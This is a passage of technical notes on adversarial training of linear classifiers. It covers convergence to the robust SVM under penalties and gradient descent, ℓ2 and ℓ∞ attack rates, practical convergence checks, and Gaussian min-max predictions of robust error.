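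Feng and Paudice prove a formula for a single training example, and it matches the upper rows of the table. The formula gives the robust SVM direction by moving each coordinate of the example towards zero by ε and setting any coordinate smaller than ε in magnitude to zero. It applies here because the first example alone determines the margin.

The next table follows the penalised solution for the exponential loss at two radii.

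| λ | Length of w_λ, ε = 0.25 | Angle from the limit, ε = 0.25 | Angle from the limit, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5.7 | 20.7° | 10.2° |
| 10⁻⁴ | 18.6 | 13.9° | 5.9° |
| 10⁻⁸ | 50.8 | 8.1° | 1.5° |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 120.6 | 4.6° | 0.05° |

At ε = 0.25, the ordinary SVM is 26.6° from the limit, the robust SVM. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the penalised solution has covered only about half of that angle, but its robust margin is already 0.243, within 3% of the maximum of 0.25. The margin changes little with direction near its maximum, so a margin close to the maximum does not guarantee a direction close to the limit.

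The results at the two radii differ because of the second example. At ε = 0.1, its attacked score under the robust SVM is higher than the first example's, and the gap grows in proportion to the length of w. The second example's share of the loss therefore shrinks like a power of λ, and so does the angle.

At ε = 0.25 both examples have the same attacked score under the robust SVM. The scores are a/4 and (a + b)/4, so b does nothing for the first example but still helps the second. Setting the derivatives for a and b to zero and dividing one equation by the other gives

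a = b(1 + e^(b/4)).

So b keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of a. The angle, which is about b/a, shrinks like log log(1/λ)/log(1/λ). Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with no penalty approaches the robust SVM on these data at the same rate, with the number of steps in place of 1/λ.

Between ε = 1/4 and 3/8, b tends to a finite value, 4 log((1/2 − ε)/(ε − 1/4)), and the angle shrinks like 1/log(1/λ). From ε = 3/8 up to 1/2, the penalised solution points exactly along (1, 0) for every λ, because the attack radius is at least as large as the average second coordinate. So even with only two examples, convergence can range from immediate to extremely slow, depending on the radius.

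### The hinge loss reaches the limit early

The hinge loss is zero at finite scores, so the weights need not diverge and the second step of the proof fails. Rosset and colleagues handle this loss separately and show that the smallest score tends to 1. In fact, the minimiser is exactly the robust SVM for every positive λ below some threshold.

To see why, take the optimality conditions of the robust SVM, which Feng and Paudice write out for ℓ∞ attacks. They state that

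ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ, where zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ − εg.

Here g is a subgradient of the dual norm at ŵ. For an ℓ∞ attack, each entry of g is the sign of the corresponding weight, or a number between −1 and 1 if that weight is zero. Each zᵢ is a training example after a worst-case attack on ŵ, multiplied by its label. Each multiplier αᵢ is non-negative, and is zero if the example's score after the attack exceeds 1.

The penalised hinge problem has nearly the same conditions. Its minimiser satisfies 2λw = Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ, where βᵢ is the slope of the hinge loss with its sign reversed. The slope is 0 if the attacked score is above 1, 1 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if the score is exactly 1. Setting βᵢ = 2λαᵢ makes ŵ satisfy these conditions, provided no βᵢ exceeds 1. So the penalised solution is the robust SVM whenever

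λ ≤ 1 / (2 maxᵢ αᵢ).

If several sets of multipliers satisfy the conditions, the one with the smallest maximum gives the threshold.

A cruder threshold for λ needs only the margin M. Taking the inner product of ŵ with both sides of its formula shows that the multipliers sum to ‖ŵ‖₂² = 1/M². No multiplier can exceed this sum, so any λ up to M²/2 is small enough. In the two-point example at ε = 1/4, the first example has multiplier 16 and the second has 0, which gives a threshold of 1/32. The penalised hinge-loss solution is exactly (4, 0) at λ = 0.03, while the exponential-loss solution is still 4.6° away at λ = 10⁻¹⁶.

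For someone who wants the robust SVM itself, this is a good reason to use the hinge loss. For clean data, Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004) give an algorithm in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* that computes the hinge solution for every λ with about as much computation as a single fit. They warn against using the least restrictive model by default and argue that the choice of penalty can be critical.

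The multipliers also let us halve the earlier bound on the direction. For any w, the sum of αᵢqᵢ(w) is at most ŵ·w, so m(w) ≤ M(u·w). A unit vector v with shortfall s therefore satisfies ‖u − v‖₂² ≤ 2s/M.

### When the attack leaves the direction unchanged

Geometrically, the formula for ŵ means that the robust SVM is the ordinary SVM of the attacked points zᵢ, which the attack has all moved by the same vector εg. This shows when the attack will rotate the classifier, but it doesn't give a way to compute ŵ, because g depends on ŵ.

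Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study a case where the rotation has a simple form. In their data the first coordinate equals yr/2 and determines the label, the other coordinates are Gaussian noise, and the attacker can change only the first coordinate, by at most ε < r/2. The attack moves every point towards the true boundary. The robust SVM points along (r/2 − ε, γ̃θ), where θ is the unit vector with the largest margin on the noise coordinates and γ̃ is that margin. As ε grows, the classifier puts relatively less weight on the first coordinate, the only one that carries information about the label.

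An ℓ2 attack does not rotate the limit direction, because g is then equal to u and every point moves by ε straight towards the classifier's boundary. In the two-point example, for every radius below 0.559, the limit direction under an ℓ2 attack is (2, 1), the same as that of the ordinary SVM.

The same holds whenever the penalty norm is the dual of the attack norm. For every w with ‖w‖∗ = 1, the attack lowers every score by exactly ε, so the robust and ordinary SVM solutions for that penalty point in the same direction and differ only in length. If ŵ₀ is the ordinary solution, with ‖ŵ₀‖∗ = 1/γ, then the robust solution is ŵ₀ multiplied by γ/(γ − ε).

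On separable data, the shortest w in the dual norm that meets the clean constraints is also the linear classifier that separates the training data at the largest attack radius. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) derive this in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* from a result by Ben-Tal and colleagues on robust optimisation. Clean training with a vanishing dual-norm penalty therefore finds the most robust separator of the training set without any adversarial examples. The result does not cover the error on fresh inputs.

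The effect appears in the Gaussian mixture that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyse. They find that when the data are robustly separable, adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks does not change standard accuracy, but training against ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks lowers it.

For a positive λ, an ℓ2 attack generally changes the solution. With the exponential loss, the attack multiplies the clean loss by e^(ε‖w‖₂), which depends only on the length of w, so the best vector of any given length is the same with and without the attack. As λ varies, both problems therefore trace out the same curve of solutions but reach each point at a different λ. With the logistic loss, the curves can differ, though they tend to the same direction.

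### Other penalties and other losses

Rosset and colleagues prove their theorem for penalties of the form λ‖w‖ₚᵖ with any p ≥ 1. The proof above carries over if we measure length in the penalty's norm, except for the last step, which uses Euclidean geometry. The limit then has the largest robust margin among all w of length 1 in that norm. The power on the norm does not change the limit, since with either λ‖w‖₂ or λ‖w‖₂² the solution has the lowest loss among vectors of its length.

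With an ℓ1 penalty, several directions may share the largest robust margin, in which case the theorem guarantees only that every limit point is one of them. The two-point example has no such tie. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its limit with the ℓ1 penalty is (1, 0) at every radius from zero up to 1/2, whereas with the Euclidean penalty the limit turns gradually from (2, 1) as the radius grows. The robust and ordinary SVMs therefore coincide again, now for a different pair of norms. This does not establish which penalty gives the lower error on fresh data.

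Rosset and colleagues' theorem requires that ℓ((1 − η)t)/ℓ(t) grow without bound for every η between 0 and 1, as t grows or, for the hinge loss, as t approaches 1 from below. A slightly lower score must therefore eventually give a far larger loss than a slightly higher one, so that the worst example dominates the total. A loss such as 1/t fails this condition, because the ratio stays at 1/(1 − η).

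If ℓ(t) = 1/t for large t, the equal-length comparison gives 1/m(w_λ) ≤ n/(RM), so it guarantees only that the robust margin is at least M/n. The margin may therefore fall short of M by a constant factor, whereas under the exponential loss the shortfall is at most log(n)/R, which vanishes.

For a loss that falls like t^(−b), Ji and colleagues construct clean datasets whose largest margin does not shrink with n, but on which the penalised solution tends to a direction with a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)). They also construct a convex, decreasing loss that alternates between e^(−t) and 1/t infinitely often, and whose penalised solution does not converge to any direction. Both constructions use clean data, the case ε = 0, so no version of the theorem for attacked data can include these losses.

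### Data that are not robustly separable

If ε exceeds γ, the unpenalised training loss has a finite minimiser. As λ tends to 0, w_λ itself converges, not just its direction, and its limit is the shortest minimiser of that loss.

Let w₀ be the shortest minimiser of the loss. The penalised solution w_λ does at least as well as w₀ on loss plus penalty, and no better on the loss alone, so its penalty can be no larger and w_λ is never longer than w₀. Any limit point of w_λ as λ → 0 minimises the loss and is at most as long as w₀, so it must be w₀.

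When two input coordinates are identical, several ways of dividing the weight between them can be optimal under ℓ∞ attacks. The Euclidean penalty splits the weight equally, however small λ is.

When ε = γ, the penalised solution can either diverge or stay bounded as λ shrinks. It diverges for the one-dimensional dataset with yx equal to 1 and 2, where ε = 1, but is zero for every λ in the two-point example, where ε = 1/2.

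Clean data have a similar borderline case, in which some examples can be separated without affecting the rest. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, prove that gradient descent then follows a ray that need not start at the origin. The ray's direction has the largest margin on the separable examples, and its offset is the finite optimum for the others. Ji and colleagues extend this result to the penalised path. Both results assume that scores are linear in w, but attacked scores are not, so neither result applies directly to ε = γ.

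### Computing the limit

The penalised solution can approach its limit very slowly, so the reliable way to find that limit is to solve the robust SVM directly as a convex program. Under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, linear constraints can express the dual norm, much as in the programs for γ, so the problem becomes a quadratic program. Under an ℓ2 attack, it is enough to solve the ordinary SVM and multiply the solution by γ/(γ − ε).

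If ε ≥ γ, the constraints have no solution and the solver should report the problem as infeasible. If ε is just below γ, a solution exists, but its length, 1/M, is very large, so numerical trouble is likely.

Donhauser and colleagues fit their penalised models with the modelling package CVXPY and the solver Mosek, and switch to the constrained program for the limit λ → 0. They say they switch because the unpenalised problem has many optimal solutions. There is a stronger reason for the logistic loss on robustly separable data, where the unpenalised problem has no optimal solution.

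The robust SVM then provides a test for any numerical penalty path. Its length gives the largest robust margin, M = 1/‖ŵ‖₂. For every λ, the robust margin of the computed w_λ must lie between

M − (log(n) + c)/‖w_λ‖₂ and M,

where c is 0 for the exponential loss and 0.37 for the logistic loss once all attacked scores are positive. A value above M points to a mistake in the code or an inaccurate robust SVM. A value below the lower limit means that the solver has stopped too early.

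A solver can easily stop too early. At the solution, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, which has size 2λ‖w_λ‖₂. In the two-point example with ε = 1/4 and λ = 10⁻⁸, this is about 10⁻⁶. A solver that accepts any gradient below 10⁻⁵ can therefore stop before the penalty noticeably affects the result, and return a direction that depends on where it started. If the software averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, its λ corresponds to nλ here.

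A path can pass the margin test while its direction is still far from the limit, as it did at λ = 10⁻⁴, where the gap was 13.9°, so the angle between w_λ and ŵ is also worth computing. If this angle is still shrinking at the smallest λ the solver can handle, errors measured there are those of the penalised classifier at that λ and may differ from those of the robust SVM.

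## What gradient descent finds with no penalty

On robustly separable data, gradient descent on the adversarial loss with no penalty converges in direction to the robust SVM. Solutions with a vanishing ℓ2 penalty have the same limit, and both approach it very slowly.

For clean data, Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges to the direction of the ordinary SVM, and that the distance to this direction typically shrinks like 1/log t after t steps. Under the exponential loss, an example with score s contributes to each step in proportion to e^(−s). As w grows, the examples with the lowest scores account for nearly the whole step, so w becomes a non-negative combination of those examples, which is the form given by the SVM's optimality conditions.

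Adversarial training complicates this argument because the attacked examples move whenever w does.

### A step always makes progress along the robust SVM

Li and colleagues analyse the following procedure, as do Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. Start from w = 0. At each step, find the worst perturbation of every example for the current w, then take a gradient step as if the perturbed examples were fixed data. For a linear classifier the step is

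w ← w + η Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ − εg.

Here η is the step size, and g is a subgradient of the dual norm at the current w. The weight pᵢ is the negative slope of the loss at example i's attacked score. At w = 0 no perturbation changes the score, so the first step uses the clean examples and g = 0.

For a linear classifier, holding the perturbations fixed when taking the gradient is exact. Charles and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is also a gradient of the maximised loss, or a subgradient if several perturbations are equally bad.

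As before, let u be the unit vector with the largest robust margin, M. Since g has attack norm at most 1, g·u is at most ‖u‖∗, and therefore

u·zᵢ ≥ yᵢ(u·xᵢ) − ε‖u‖∗ ≥ M.

The attacker chose the perturbation to reduce the margin of w, so it cannot reduce the margin of u more than the worst attack on u would. Each step therefore moves w along u by at least ηM Σᵢpᵢ, whatever the current value of w. Li and colleagues prove this inequality for the exponential loss and use it to derive both their loss bounds and their directional results.

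The inequality gives a quick result for the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates w only when it meets a misclassified example. Charles and colleagues run it on ℓ2-attacked examples with inputs of length at most 1. After T updates, w has a component of at least T(γ − ε) along u, while its length is at most √T(1 + ε). Both can hold only if

T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))².

The algorithm therefore stops after at most that many updates, with a margin of at least ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 9 updates. The perceptron does not improve the margin after it stops, whereas the logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, so gradient descent on them keeps increasing it.

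### Why the limit is the same as with a penalty

The argument is shortest for the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. Because the weights pᵢ add up to the total adversarial loss L, the inequality above gives ‖∇L‖₂ ≥ ML. Gradient descent lowers L at the rate ‖∇L‖₂², so log L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖₂²/L, which is at least M‖∇L‖₂. The length of w grows no faster than ‖∇L‖₂, so log L falls by at least M for every unit of length that w gains.

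At the start L = n, so log L ≤ log(n) − M‖w‖₂ from then on. The smallest attacked score m(w) is at least −log L, which gives

m(w)/‖w‖₂ ≥ M − log(n)/‖w‖₂.

The penalised solution satisfies the same bound. A vector on the descent path therefore has the same guaranteed robust margin as a penalised solution of equal length, although the two vectors generally differ. The last step of the earlier proof then applies unchanged, so the direction of w tends to u.

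With discrete steps, Li and colleagues obtain the same kind of bound with an additional constant of about 1 + ε√d in the numerator. The length of w grows like log(t)/M, so their theorem gives 1 − cos θ of order log(n)/log t, where θ is the angle to the robust SVM. The angle is therefore of order 1/√(log t). The theorem covers attack norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For ℓ∞ attacks, they replace each |wⱼ| in the ℓ1 norm with a smooth approximation.

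A small example shows the limit under an ℓ∞ attack. The two inputs are (10, 1) with label +1 and (−10, −1) with label −1, so both examples have yx = (10, 1). Clean gradient descent moves along (10, 1) at every step. With adversarial training at ε = 0.5, every step after the first moves along (9.5, 0.5), and w turns towards that direction. It is about 3° from the first axis, compared with 5.7° for (10, 1). The direction with the largest margin in the attack norm is the first axis, (1, 0), so the robust SVM direction, (9.5, 0.5), lies between that axis and the ordinary SVM direction, (10, 1).

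### Under ℓ2 attacks, a margin of ε comes quickly

The adversarial loss is not smooth, and the standard guarantee for non-smooth convex problems is an error of order 1/√t. Charles and colleagues prove a much faster rate, about log²(t)/t, for the logistic loss under ℓ2 attacks. This is possible because the Euclidean norm has a kink only at the origin. The first step moves w away from the origin, and w never returns because its component along u never shrinks.

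Their main conclusion is that gradient descent on attacked examples reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), while clean descent can need exponentially many. A margin of ε is enough to classify every attacked training example correctly. The proof for clean descent uses one example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and starts from the badly chosen weights (0, c). The paper's lower bound on the number of clean steps, exp(c/(1 − ε)), is too large. The first weight grows like log t and the second never changes, so clean descent reaches margin ε after about exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)) steps. That is still exponential, as the following counts for c = 10 and η = 1 show.

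| ε | Steps of clean descent to reach margin ε | Steps under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 320 | 6 |
| 0.9 | about 900 million | 13 |

Clean descent slows down once it classifies the example correctly with some room to spare, because the example's weight pᵢ then decays exponentially. In adversarial training, the attacked score stays negative until the margin reaches ε, so pᵢ stays above 1/2 and the steps stay large. The attack term also shrinks the model's useless second weight, which clean descent does not change.

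Once the margin passes ε, the attacked score is positive and the steps start to shrink again. Charles and colleagues see this in experiments on synthetic points in the plane and on two species from the Iris flower dataset, where the margin rises quickly to ε and then grows more slowly. Reaching a margin of ε quickly therefore does not imply fast progress to the robust SVM.

The speed also depends on using gradient steps. Suppose the learner instead adds each round's adversarial examples to the training set and refits with an arbitrary perfect separator. Charles and colleagues construct a case with two training examples in which such a learner can keep a small margin for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, keeps the polynomial guarantee with high probability if the learner averages the weights over the run.

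### The fast ℓ2 rate depends on the attack radius

Li and colleagues report a directional error of about 1/√T after T steps of adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks, against 1/log T for clean training. Both methods converge to the ordinary SVM direction. The 1/√T rate describes a series of separate runs, each with its own attack radius, which is closer to γ for larger T, so it does not establish that the attack alone gives an exponential speed-up.

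Their proof splits w into a part along u and a sideways part. The sideways part stays below a constant K, so the directional error is roughly K/‖w‖₂, and faster convergence requires longer weights. For the length they prove

‖w_T‖₂ ≥ log( T(γ − ε)² / (C log²T) ) / (γ − ε),

where C depends on the step size, the number of examples and the geometry of the support vectors, the examples at the smallest distance from the SVM boundary.

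With a fixed radius, this grows like log(T)/(γ − ε). An attack of radius 0.95γ makes the weights about 20 times longer than clean training does for the same number of steps, which is useful, but the error still falls like 1/log T. The numerator is a logarithm, so only a small denominator can make the length grow like a power of T. Li and colleagues therefore let γ − ε shrink like log(T)/√T, which gives a length of order √T/log T. (The exact gap in their proof makes the logarithm in the bound zero. A gap √e times as large makes it 1 and leaves the rate unchanged.)

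The reason is again the size of the steps. An example at distance γ from the boundary has an attacked score of (γ − ε)‖w‖₂. Its weight in the gradient starts to decay once that score is well above zero, which happens when ‖w‖₂ reaches around 1/(γ − ε). Until then, w keeps growing in nearly full steps. In a longer run, the steps stay large until the end only if the radius ε is closer to γ.

This is difficult to use in practice because one has to know γ to within about 1/√T, and a radius slightly above γ gives a finite minimiser instead. The cone program that computes γ also returns the maximum-margin direction, so anyone who can set the radius this precisely already has that direction.

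The bound on the sideways part also assumes that the support vectors span the whole input space, which is impossible when there are more dimensions than examples. Under an ℓ2 attack, w stays in the span of the training inputs, so it should be enough for the support vectors to span that subspace. If the inputs are linearly independent, this still requires every example to be a support vector.

### ℓ∞ attacks with any constant step size

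Under an ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ1 norm in the loss has a kink wherever any weight is zero. The robust SVM often has many zero weights, so gradient descent can keep crossing kinks no matter how large w grows. The theorem of Li and colleagues also limits the step size, which according to Feng and Paudice must be exponentially small in √d, far smaller than anyone uses in practice.

Feng and Paudice remove this restriction. For the logistic loss and any constant η > 0, they prove that the direction converges to the robust SVM with an error of order log log t/log t.

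For the part along u, they combine the inequality for a single step with an upper bound on the smallest score. Write v for u·w. Some example always has an attacked score of at most Mv, so the logistic weights add up to at least e^(−Mv)/2. One step therefore raises v by at least (ηM/2)e^(−Mv), which means that e^(Mv) rises by at least ηM²/2. Adding up the steps gives

v ≥ (1/M) log(1 + ηM²t/2).

The sideways part is harder to control. Feng and Paudice compare w with a reference point that moves outwards along u. By convexity, the squared distance between the two can grow only from the squared lengths of the steps or when the reference point has a higher loss than w. The squared lengths have a finite sum for every η, because the steps eventually shrink at least as fast as t^(−3/4), so the proof works without a limit on the step size. This comparison bounds the sideways part by a multiple of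 √(log t), which recovers the older rate. Feng and Paudice then shift the reference point sideways by about log log t, in a direction that lowers the loss on the support vectors, which improves the bound to a multiple of log log t.

The two-point data with ε = 1/4 show that no better rate holds for all datasets. On these data, the first weight grows like 4 log t and the second like 4 log log t, for every step size. The formula log log t/log t gives an error of 0.19 after a million steps and still gives 0.12 after 10¹². With η = 1, the actual error after a million steps is about 0.20, an angle of nearly 12°, while the training loss is about 0.000016.

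### A dataset that defeats every step size

For any one dataset, the theorem implies that the loss falls roughly like 1/t. The constant in front can be enormous, however, and Feng and Paudice show that no choice of step size repairs this. For each attack radius ε below 2 and each number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a single training example with label +1,

x = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small coordinates.

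The length of x is √5, and the robust SVM points along the first axis with robust margin 2 − ε. Only the dimension, 16T⁴ + 1, depends on T.

Every small coordinate is below ε, so the attacker can reverse its sign. The ideal weight on it is zero, but gradient descent cannot settle there. The first step uses the clean example and makes all the small weights slightly positive. The next step pushes each one down by nearly ηε, which makes them negative, and the step after that pushes them back up. The weights all change sign together, and the ℓ1 norm sums their absolute values over q² coordinates.

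For ε = 1 and T = 65, there are about 286 million coordinates and q is 16,900. If η is above roughly 0.015, the flipping weights lower the score by more than the first weight raises it, and the loss rises from 0.69 to at least about 16 after 65 steps. If η is smaller, the first weight cannot exceed 1 in 65 steps, so the loss stays above 0.31. Clean gradient descent on the same example with η = 1 reaches a loss of about 0.003. The general theorem gives a weaker lower bound on the loss, log(1 + ε/192), which is 0.005 for ε = 1.

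The loss on this example also rises infinitely often, even though it tends to zero. Once the steps are small, the upward push on a small weight is slightly stronger than the downward push, so a pair of steps that starts and ends with these weights positive leaves them slightly larger. Over such a pair, the first coordinate raises the attacked score by about 2ηp(2 − ε)², where p is the example's weight in the gradient, and the coordinates with small weights lower it by about 2ηp(εq − 1). The second amount is far larger, so the score falls over the pair and at least one of the two steps must raise the loss.

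For clean logistic regression, by contrast, Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 theorem by Wu and colleagues showing that with a large step size, the loss may rise at first but eventually falls at every step. A step size proportional to T then brings the loss down to about 1/T² after T steps. There is no corresponding guarantee for ℓ∞ attacks.

The construction uses one example with 286 million carefully chosen coordinates, so we can infer little from it about typical data. But it shows that any guarantee on the loss after T steps of constant-step gradient descent must depend on the dimension or something else that grows with it, and not only on the robust margin and the length of the data.

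### Faster methods

Gradient descent approaches the robust SVM slowly because its steps shrink along with the loss. The simplest remedy is to divide each step by the sum of the weights pᵢ, which is called normalised gradient descent. With infinitely small steps, this follows the same path as unnormalised gradient descent, but faster. Each unit of training time adds at least M to the component along u, so for the exponential loss, the robust margin is within log(n)/(Mτ) of the maximum after time τ.

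On the two-point data with η = 1 and ε = 1/4, the directional error is about 0.065 after 1,000 normalised steps and 0.0002 after a million, compared with 0.20 after a million steps of plain gradient descent. The individual weights pᵢ soon become too small for double precision, but the method uses only their ratios, which one can compute from differences between the scores.

Li and colleagues note that normalised gradient descent on clean data has a rate similar to their fast ℓ2 result. This suggests that their speed-up comes mainly from keeping the steps large, which does not require an attack.

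Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) develop faster methods for maximising the margin in *Faster margin maximization rates for generic and adversarially robust optimization methods*. They treat training as a repeated game. One player chooses w to raise a weighted average of the scores, and the other shifts the weights towards the examples with the lowest scores. The value of this game is the largest margin, so an algorithm that solves it quickly also finds a large margin quickly. According to Feng and Paudice, the faster robust rates apply to optimisers other than plain gradient descent, and the analysis does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks.

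That exclusion matters because ℓ∞ is the most common attack in practice. Normalised steps work well on the two-point data because both weights stay positive and never cross a kink. They do not help with Feng and Paudice's single example, where the small weights still flip sign and the attacked score stays negative up to step T for every step size.

### Checking whether training has reached its limit

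A small training loss doesn't show that the direction has converged, because the loss falls roughly like 1/t while the directional error can fall like log log t/log t. A nearly flat plot of the direction doesn't show convergence either. On the two-point data, doubling the run from one million to two million steps lowers the formula's error only from 0.19 to 0.18. Plotting the direction against log t makes such slow drift much easier to see.

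The loss does have one useful threshold, which Charles and colleagues prove for ℓ2 attacks. If the average logistic loss on the n attacked training examples is at most log(2)/n, every one of them is on the correct side of the boundary. An average this low means the total loss is at most log 2, the loss of a single example with score zero, so no example can have a negative score. The same reasoning works for every attack norm. Until training reaches this threshold, it may not have found a robust separator, let alone the best one.

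After that, the robust margin of the current direction, m(w)/‖w‖₂, is a lower bound on M. The inequality for a single step supplies an upper bound at almost no cost. Every zᵢ has a component of at least M along u, and so does any weighted average of them. An average can be no shorter than its component along u, so

m(w)/‖w‖₂ ≤ M ≤ ‖Σᵢpᵢzᵢ‖₂ / Σᵢpᵢ.

The right side is the length of the gradient divided by the sum of the weights, both of which training computes anyway. If the lower bound is positive, the earlier result on direction shows that the squared distance between w/‖w‖₂ and u is at most

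2(1 − lower bound/upper bound).

After a million steps on the two-point data, the bounds are 0.2448 and 0.2510. They guarantee that the direction is within 0.223 of the robust SVM, an angle of almost 13°. The true distance is 0.204. To guarantee an angle below 1°, the bounds must agree to within about 0.015%.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, weights that keep changing sign can make the upper bound at a single step very loose. Averaging over the whole run removes most of these sign changes. If training started from w = 0 with a constant step size, the average is w/(ηP), where P is the sum of the weights pᵢ over all steps so far. The length of this average is also an upper bound on M. An occasional rise in the loss is harmless in this setting, and the gap between the bounds is a better guide to whether to stop.

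If the gap closes too slowly, one can solve for the robust SVM directly. Otherwise, the trained classifier depends on the number of steps and the step size, and any report of its error should include both.

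## Predicting the robust error in high dimensions

When the data are Gaussian and both n and d are large, theory can predict the standard and robust errors of an adversarially trained linear classifier without training one. The predictions depend on n and d only through the ratio n/d. Because d grows with n, the trained weights w stay noisy however many examples there are, whereas they would converge to a single vector if d were fixed. A few summaries of w still converge, and these determine both errors.

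The penalty must keep its influence as n grows, so in this section the training loss is an average over the examples:

minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ ) + λ‖w‖₂².

Taheri and colleagues state their main theorem with a sum of the losses, but their proof uses the average. With a sum, a fixed λ would have less and less effect as n grew, so formulas that contain λ can only apply to the average.

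### Three numbers determine the robust error

Take the Gaussian mixture x = yμ + z from before, with independent standard normal noise z and a mean μ of length V. The attacked score of a fresh example is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ = w·μ + y(w·z) − ε‖w‖∗.

For a fixed w this is a normal variable with standard deviation ‖w‖₂. Let θ be the component of w along μ, let α be the length of the rest of w, and let L = √(α² + θ²) be the whole length. Then

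robust error = Q( (Vθ − ε‖w‖∗) / L ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The standard error is the same expression with ε = 0. So the robust error depends on w only through its alignment θ, the size α of the remainder, and the dual norm ‖w‖∗.

Under an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is L, so the robust error simplifies to Q(ρV − ε), where ρ = θ/L is the cosine of the angle between w and μ. With V = 2 and ρ = 0.8, the standard error is Q(1.6), about 5.5%, and the robust error for an attack of radius 1 is Q(0.6), about 27%.

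For a generalised linear model, the robust error depends on the same three numbers, with θ now measured along the true weight vector w⋆. If w⋆ has length 1 and the input coordinates are independent, the robust error is the probability that θSy + αG is less than ε‖w‖∗. Here S and G are independent standard normal variables, and y is the label the model produces when w⋆·x = S. If the coordinates are correlated, the definitions of θ and α also involve the covariance matrix.

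Taheri and colleagues prove that the error of any sequence of classifiers converges if these three numbers do. Finding the numbers for a trained classifier is the hard part, because training makes w depend on the same noise that determines the scores.

### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT) handles this dependence by comparing two optimisation problems. The primary problem contains an n × d matrix G of independent standard normal entries:

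Φ = min over w, max over v, of  v·Gw + J(w, v).

The auxiliary problem has two independent standard normal vectors in place of the matrix, g with d entries and h with n entries:

φ = min over w, max over v, of  ‖v‖₂ (g·w) + ‖w‖₂ (h·v) + J(w, v).

In both problems, w and v range over closed, bounded, convex sets. The function J must be continuous, convex in w and concave in v, and it must not depend on G, g or h. Under these conditions, for every number c and every t > 0,

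P(|Φ − c| > t) ≤ 2 P(|φ − c| > t).

So if the auxiliary value concentrates near c, the primary value does too. The second part of the theorem concerns the minimiser, and Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024) state it compactly in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*. If forcing w to stay outside some open set raises the auxiliary minimum by a fixed amount, then the primary minimiser lies inside that set with high probability. For instance, if the auxiliary minimiser has length close to 2, so does the primary minimiser.

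The proof rests on an inequality that Gordon published in 1985. Add a term ξ‖w‖₂‖v‖₂ to the primary problem, where ξ is one more standard normal variable. The random parts of the two problems then have the same variance at every (w, v). Their covariances between (w, v) and (w′, v′) differ by

(‖w‖₂‖w′‖₂ − w·w′)(‖v‖₂‖v′‖₂ − v·v′),

which is never negative and is zero when w = w′. Gordon's inequality turns this into a statement about the optimal values, namely that the primary value is no more likely than the auxiliary value to fall below any given level. Removing ξ again costs the factor of 2, because ξ is negative half the time and a negative ξ can only lower the primary value.

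This first half needs no convexity, and it already gives a well-known bound on the smallest singular value of a random matrix. If w and v range over unit vectors and J = 0, then Φ is the smallest singular value of G (for n > d) and φ is ‖h‖₂ − ‖g‖₂, about √n − √d. A matrix with 400 rows and 100 columns therefore has a smallest singular value of at least about 20 − 10 = 10. The bound in the other direction comes from swapping the minimum and the maximum, which uses convexity, and applying the same inequality again.

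### Writing training as a min-max problem

In the Gaussian mixture, yᵢxᵢ = μ + zᵢ with standard normal zᵢ. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the zᵢ. To bring training into the form of the theorem, treat the clean scores sᵢ as free variables and use multipliers vᵢ to force them to equal w·μ + zᵢ·w:

min over w and s, max over v, of  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(sᵢ − ε‖w‖∗) + λ‖w‖₂² + (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ(w·μ + zᵢ·w − sᵢ).

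The data matrix now appears only in the term v·Zw. The remaining terms are linear in v and jointly convex in w and s, because sᵢ − ε‖w‖∗ is concave and ℓ is convex and non-increasing.

The theorem also requires bounded sets. For positive λ, the minimiser does at least as well as w = 0, so λ‖w‖₂² ≤ ℓ(0), and we can restrict w to a ball of fixed radius without changing the solution. This radius grows without limit as λ tends to 0, so we must treat λ = 0 separately.

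In a generalised linear model the labels depend on the inputs, which would make J depend on the matrix. Taheri and colleagues avoid this by splitting each input into its component along w⋆, which determines the label, and the perpendicular remainder, which is independent of the label. They apply the theorem only to the remainder.

### A budget for fitting noise

Replace v·Zw by ‖v‖₂(g·w) + ‖w‖₂(h·v), and write

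cᵢ = w·μ + ‖w‖₂hᵢ.

These cᵢ are distributed like the scores that w would give to examples it had never seen. Maximising over the direction of v leaves

(‖v‖₂/n) ( ‖c − s‖₂ + g·w ).

The maximum over the length of v is infinite unless ‖s − c‖₂ ≤ −g·w. The auxiliary problem therefore amounts to a constraint on how far training can move the scores s from the fresh scores c.

For an ℓ2 attack, the best choice for the part of w perpendicular to μ is to point it opposite to g, which makes −g·w about α√d. (The part along μ contributes only a term of constant size.) After division by √n, the constraint becomes

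root mean square of (sᵢ − cᵢ)  ≤  α √(d/n).

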